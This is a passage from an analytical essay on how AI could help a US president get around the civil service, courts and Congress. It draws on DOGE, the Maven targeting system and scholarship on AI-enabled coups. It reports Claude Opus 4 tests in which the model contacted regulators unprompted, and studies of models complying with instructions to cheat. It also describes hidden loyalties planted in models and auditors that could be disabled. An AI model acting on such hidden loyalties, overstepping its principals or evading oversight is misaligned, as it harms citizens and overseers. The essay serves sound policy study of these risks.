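|---|---|---|---|
| Could they learn of the use? | Yes, immediately | Partly, through complaints | Partly, because the government gave them false information |
| Had they authority over the actor? | Over access, until someone replaced them | To investigate, but not to give orders | Yes |
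| Were they independent? | Partly, through civil service law | In law, but the president removed many | Yes |
| Could they stop or punish? | Only by refusing | They could only report and refer | Yes, but the Supreme Court suspended one of the main orders |
| Did they act in time? | Yes, but the delay was short | The Social Security review began about a year later | Some orders came within months, the final ruling on personnel records after 21 |

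Officials may become less willing to refuse orders if they lose their legal protection from dismissal. The Trump administration has bypassed the procedures in civil service law and fired federal employees by relying directly on Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power. According to Wagner's *Judge* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman ruled in October 2026 that such firings are illegal. An appeals court was due to consider a similar dispute over two immigration judges in the autumn (CBS News, *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*, 2026).

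DOGE shows that a president can overcome officials' refusals without replacing anyone with AI. It had perhaps a dozen people at Social Security and needed only one compliant acting head. But a team that small could read very little of the records it obtained. Eleven people, each assessing one record a minute, would need over 220 working years to get through 300 million records. At the same speed, 100,000 copies of an AI model would need 50 hours.

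### Maven and the school in Minab

An official's refusal matters most when the order is to kill someone. Maven, which began as a Pentagon project to analyse drone video, is now a Palantir system that helps officers choose targets. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) uses Maven to show how much labour AI can save, since 20 people using AI can do work that once took 2,000.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Palantir's Maven software had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at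 fault. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A human decision isn't necessarily a careful one. Suppose 20 people working in two equal shifts had to check 1,000 targets in a day. Each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time, or 24 hours if there were 2,000 people. The real figures are unknown, and officers may have approved many of the targets before the war, when they had more time. But if the reports of outdated intelligence are right, the useful check would have been for someone to spend an hour comparing the intelligence with a recent photograph of the building.

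The military's investigators can see the targeting records, but they work for the organisation they are investigating. Outsiders can't yet tell whether a reviewer objected to this target, or whether anyone had enough time to do so.

### How AI could strengthen a president

Rozenshtein describes five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the White House:

- **Emergency powers.** AI helps foreign attackers as well as the government. After an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, a president could order wide surveillance of networks and payments, and might never dismantle it. Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies.
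- **Perfect enforcement.** Legislators have written harsh laws on the assumption that officials will ignore most minor violations. A system that finds every visa overstay or tax error would make the same laws much more severe.
- **Information dominance.** The First Amendment doesn't limit how much the government itself may say. AI could send every voter a different defence of the same scandal at almost no cost.
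- **The "double black box".** Officials can't fully explain an AI system's decisions, and secrecy keeps outsiders from examining them. A military system might also complete a cyberattack before anyone in Congress hears of it.
- **Unitary control.** A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo in the government against the president's likely views, including on subjects the president has never thought about.

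The first four extend what a president can do, while unitary control determines whether the rest of the government complies. Rozenshtein, who worked in the Justice Department, thinks the difficulty of managing millions of employees has restrained presidents more than the Constitution has.

Some of these mechanisms still need people. If AI finds two million people who have overstayed their visas, the government still needs officers to arrest them and places to hold them, and Congress controls the money for both. In Rozenshtein's example of a cyberattack, the system acts under authority delegated in advance, and the president learns of the operation hours later. Such a system weakens Congress but does little to strengthen the president's personal control.

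Unitary control is the most plausible of the five in the near term because it doesn't require replacing anyone. In early 2025 DOGE used Llama 2, a model Meta had released for anyone to run, to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resignation. It also used AI to assess employees' descriptions of their weekly work. The same method could search messages for signs of dissent. A clerk who expects software to read every message will probably be more hesitant to warn a colleague, and especially a journalist.

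DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, agrees that AI could concentrate power, but expects a greater change from AI that helps the president decide than from AI that carries out orders. He envisions a single model in the Oval Office, with separate agents for subjects such as defence and finance. Most federal rules on AI are executive orders or agency directives, which don't legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance, and Congress could refuse to fund the model unless it kept records of its prompts and answers.

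A president with better advice would still need somebody to carry out the decision. DiNapoli's model would therefore be most dangerous combined with Rozenshtein's, since the president could use one to learn what thousands of officials were doing and the other to help make them comply.

### What disappears with human staff

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect four losses if AI agents do the work of officials. The DOGE cases help to assess all four.

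The most obvious check that officials provide is **refusal**. They have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and a later government might prosecute them if they follow an illegal order. Their consciences and their neighbours' opinions may also hold them back. AI systems have none of these reasons to refuse unless somebody builds in a substitute. Refusal only caused a short delay at Social Security, and Australian officials' objections didn't stop Robodebt. But refusal has been decisive in other cases. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

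Numbers help explain the difference. If an order needs ten officers and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

One official's refusal won't matter if the leader can quickly find a replacement, but it may if other officials are waiting for someone to refuse first. Copies of one AI model don't decide independently, so if they receive the same instructions, they will usually all refuse or all comply.

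**Leaks** could disappear too. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the military spoke up. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the government to insist on AI that keeps government secrets, and then perhaps to assign that AI the work it most wants to hide. Developers can choose whether to build AI this way. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact regulators or journalists about fraud in simulated company files when its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. But few agencies would buy a system that might do this, and a model that misread the files could accuse innocent people.

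Human work also causes **delay**, which gives courts time to act. Hollander first restricted DOGE's access about two months after DOGE began, which was quick for a court. If an AI system had copied, analysed and used the data in an afternoon, she would have had nothing left to prevent, and the victims could only have sought damages. Suits for damages are also slow. A proposed class action for federal employees whose data DOGE received was still at an early stage in August 2026, when a judge declined to reconsider a decision to let it proceed (Foretek (2026), in *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*).

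**Attribution** may be the easiest of the four to preserve. In April 2026 Cote ordered the government to name 16 DOGE staff in its court records, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026). Reporters and earlier filings had already identified all of them. An AI agent that broke into a rival politician's accounts would have no face or badge to identify it, and might not reveal that it belonged to the government. But computer systems can record every instruction they receive, while conversations between people usually go unrecorded. A well-kept log might identify who gave an order more reliably than witnesses could, provided that person couldn't delete it.

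### Slow loss of influence and sudden coups

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, extends this reasoning beyond the civil service to everyone whose work or taxes a state needs. It argues that people could lose influence over their government even if nobody planned a takeover. Each step could look sensible, such as automating a tax office because the software makes fewer mistakes. An automated police force would also make protest less effective, because protesters couldn't persuade it to change sides.

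The argument resembles the intelligence curse and shares its main weakness, that voters could still protect themselves through elections. But it adds a reason to doubt that they would. The companies and agencies that gain from automation would have more and more money and information to influence elections and culture, so as people lost influence in one area, they would lose it faster in others.

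*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concerns deliberate seizures of power. Leaders have always needed many people's cooperation to stage a coup, and AI could do those people's work. The paper identifies three sources of danger. A head of government or of a company could openly order AI workforces loyal only to that leader. A developer could hide a loyalty in a model that other organisations then put into their armies and ministries. A small group could also keep the strongest systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else.

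An openly loyal AI workforce would need the most cooperation from existing institutions. Somebody would have to buy it, connect it to government systems and give it authority, and legislators could object at each stage. A hidden loyalty avoids these objections because the buyers don't know about it. The Pentagon raised this kind of risk when it claimed that Anthropic might poison a future model, though Judge Lin found no evidence that set Anthropic apart from other suppliers. Very few people would need to know about a hidden loyalty, so it would be less likely to leak than most conspiracies.

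### Newcomers who are not citizens

The older debate about sequencing concerned voters and parties who wanted something from the state. The problem with applying it to AI is that an AI system isn't a new citizen demanding jobs or a share of power. Scholars have drawn three different conclusions from this.

One view is that old institutions will fail because they relied on people. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that American checks and balances may rest on technological assumptions that AI will displace. Shefter's history of patronage suggests how this could happen. German civil servants could defend their rules against politicians because their careers depended on those rules. If a model did their work, the rules might survive, but fewer people would have an interest in defending them. A country that built its civil service early could then lose the advantage of having done so.

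AI would remove this check only if it replaced the particular officials who provide it, and only if they had been an effective check. The federal inventory contains little evidence so far of such replacement, because most entries are support tools, pilots or plans. The DOGE cases cast some doubt on whether those officials were an effective check. But automating a few posts might be enough, because a president who controlled the payments system and the database administrators' accounts could get around many officials who still had their jobs.

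The opposite view is that older institutions can still limit how people use AI, because the people who build and use it are still subject to the law. A minister who tells a model to do something illegal has still given an illegal order. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add an argument about time in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organisations adopt it, and expect adoption to take decades in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. The rapid improvement of models since then doesn't directly refute their argument, because it is about how organisations adopt AI.

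The inventory offers some support for this. Nearly 60% of the uses with a reported stage of development were still pilots or earlier. Brookings found that agencies were short of specialists and money, and that managers feared failure. Since the start of 2025 the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. But chatbots spread much faster, and more than three-quarters of the large agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot in 2025.

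Slow adoption also depends on somebody enforcing the procedures that slow it down. A cautious agency may take three years to approve a system, but that delay doesn't protect people from a leader who skips the approval. DOGE applied Llama to employees' emails within weeks of being created, and Brookings notes that the inventory doesn't cover AI deployed through DOGE.

Legal responsibility is also weakest at the top of government. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. The argument that the people who control AI systems are still subject to the law is therefore much more persuasive for a company or a city housing department than for a president.

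*The Digital Gorilla* draws a third conclusion, that society should treat AI systems as actors in their own right, alongside people, companies and the state. This has some appeal if systems make decisions that nobody specifically ordered. An AI agent that runs a benefits office for a year might start routinely rejecting certain claims without any official having chosen this, and a law that applies only to guilty officials would not cover it.

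Treating an AI system as an actor, however, only works if there is some way to influence it. A fine can't deter a model that owns nothing, and Veitch makes a similar point about sanctions in general. Officials might also welcome a new defendant to blame. The idea works better if AI systems have duties but no rights, and their controllers remain liable as well. Engineers would then have to build compliance into the system, because courts couldn't secure it by threatening the system with penalties.

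### Training AI to refuse

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break certain important laws, even on the orders of the person they work for. It contrasts these agents with the "AI henchman", which obeys its principal whatever the law requires. Congress could require the government to buy only law-following agents, so that if a president automated a department, its agents would still refuse some illegal orders.

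Rozenshtein includes the idea among his remedies but warns that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means. Suppose officials tell an agent to buy phone location data and list everyone who attended a protest. If the agent says this may be illegal, they can give it an opinion from the administration's lawyers that the order is lawful. If the agent has to accept such opinions, it offers little protection, as the Ombudsman's experience with Robodebt suggests, but if it relies on its own reading of the constitution, the company that trained it gains influence over an elected government. The agent could refer disputed cases to a court, but that would work only if a judge answered quickly and the officials couldn't switch to another model while they waited.

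An agent that obeys the law can still be misled about the facts. Officials could divide the job so that one copy joins two databases, another sorts names by postcode and a third writes letters. None of them would see the whole plan. People in large bureaucracies face the same problem, but they can learn what their colleagues are working on by talking informally.

The law itself may also be bad. Most German officials who stayed in their jobs in 1933 were following the new regime's laws. An AI agent that follows the law would have done the same, whereas a few officials resigned.

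Some developers publish rules for their models that ask for more than legal compliance. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation was needed for past seizures of power. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Anthropic tells Claude to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether people are acting openly. In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to let people use its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

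These rules address the right problem, but a government can avoid them in several ways. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models, and the company accepts that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. An agency can also run an openly released model and retrain it to obey. Government customers may treat refusals as defects and give the contract to a supplier whose model refuses less often. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, it counted Claude's refusals against the company.

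There is little direct evidence about whether models would refuse such orders under pressure. The nearest large experiment concerns ordinary cheating. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people earned more by reporting higher dice rolls, and could instruct a human or an AI model to report for them. When told to cheat as much as possible, models complied far more often than the human agents did, even though the humans could also earn more by complying. Explicitly forbidding the model to cheat on that task reduced its compliance more than general ethical reminders did.

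The dice game result matters for automated government because it shows how much a model's refusal can depend on the wording of its instructions, which the agency would control. But a dice game is very different from a coup, and developers have changed their models a great deal since. A useful test would give current models, including the versions governments buy, the powers of a tax office or a police force, order them to target a president's opponents under a plausible pretext, and compare their responses with those of officials given the same order.

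### Using AI to watch the government

AI could also help the institutions that oversee the executive. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could send real-time updates to congressional committees, comply automatically with subpoenas, or report serious violations to Congress. They also suggest using AI auditors to examine secret systems without revealing their contents. Rozenshtein proposes adding an inspector general for AI and restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995.

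An automated auditor could have detected much of what went wrong at the personnel office. The access records showed people gaining administrators' powers before completing their training. A program could have reported this the same day, whereas the final ruling took 21 months. But DOGE's staff had administrators' powers, and the career administrators had temporarily lost theirs. Anyone who can lock out a human administrator can probably switch off an auditor that runs on the same system.

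The auditor would therefore need to send its records somewhere the president doesn't control. The Government Accountability Office belongs to Congress and has already found errors in DOGE's claims about the contracts it cancelled. It would be a better place for the records than an inspector general, whom the president can remove. A president could veto a law requiring this or order agencies to disconnect the auditor. Congress could see the disconnection within hours, but someone there would still have to object to it.
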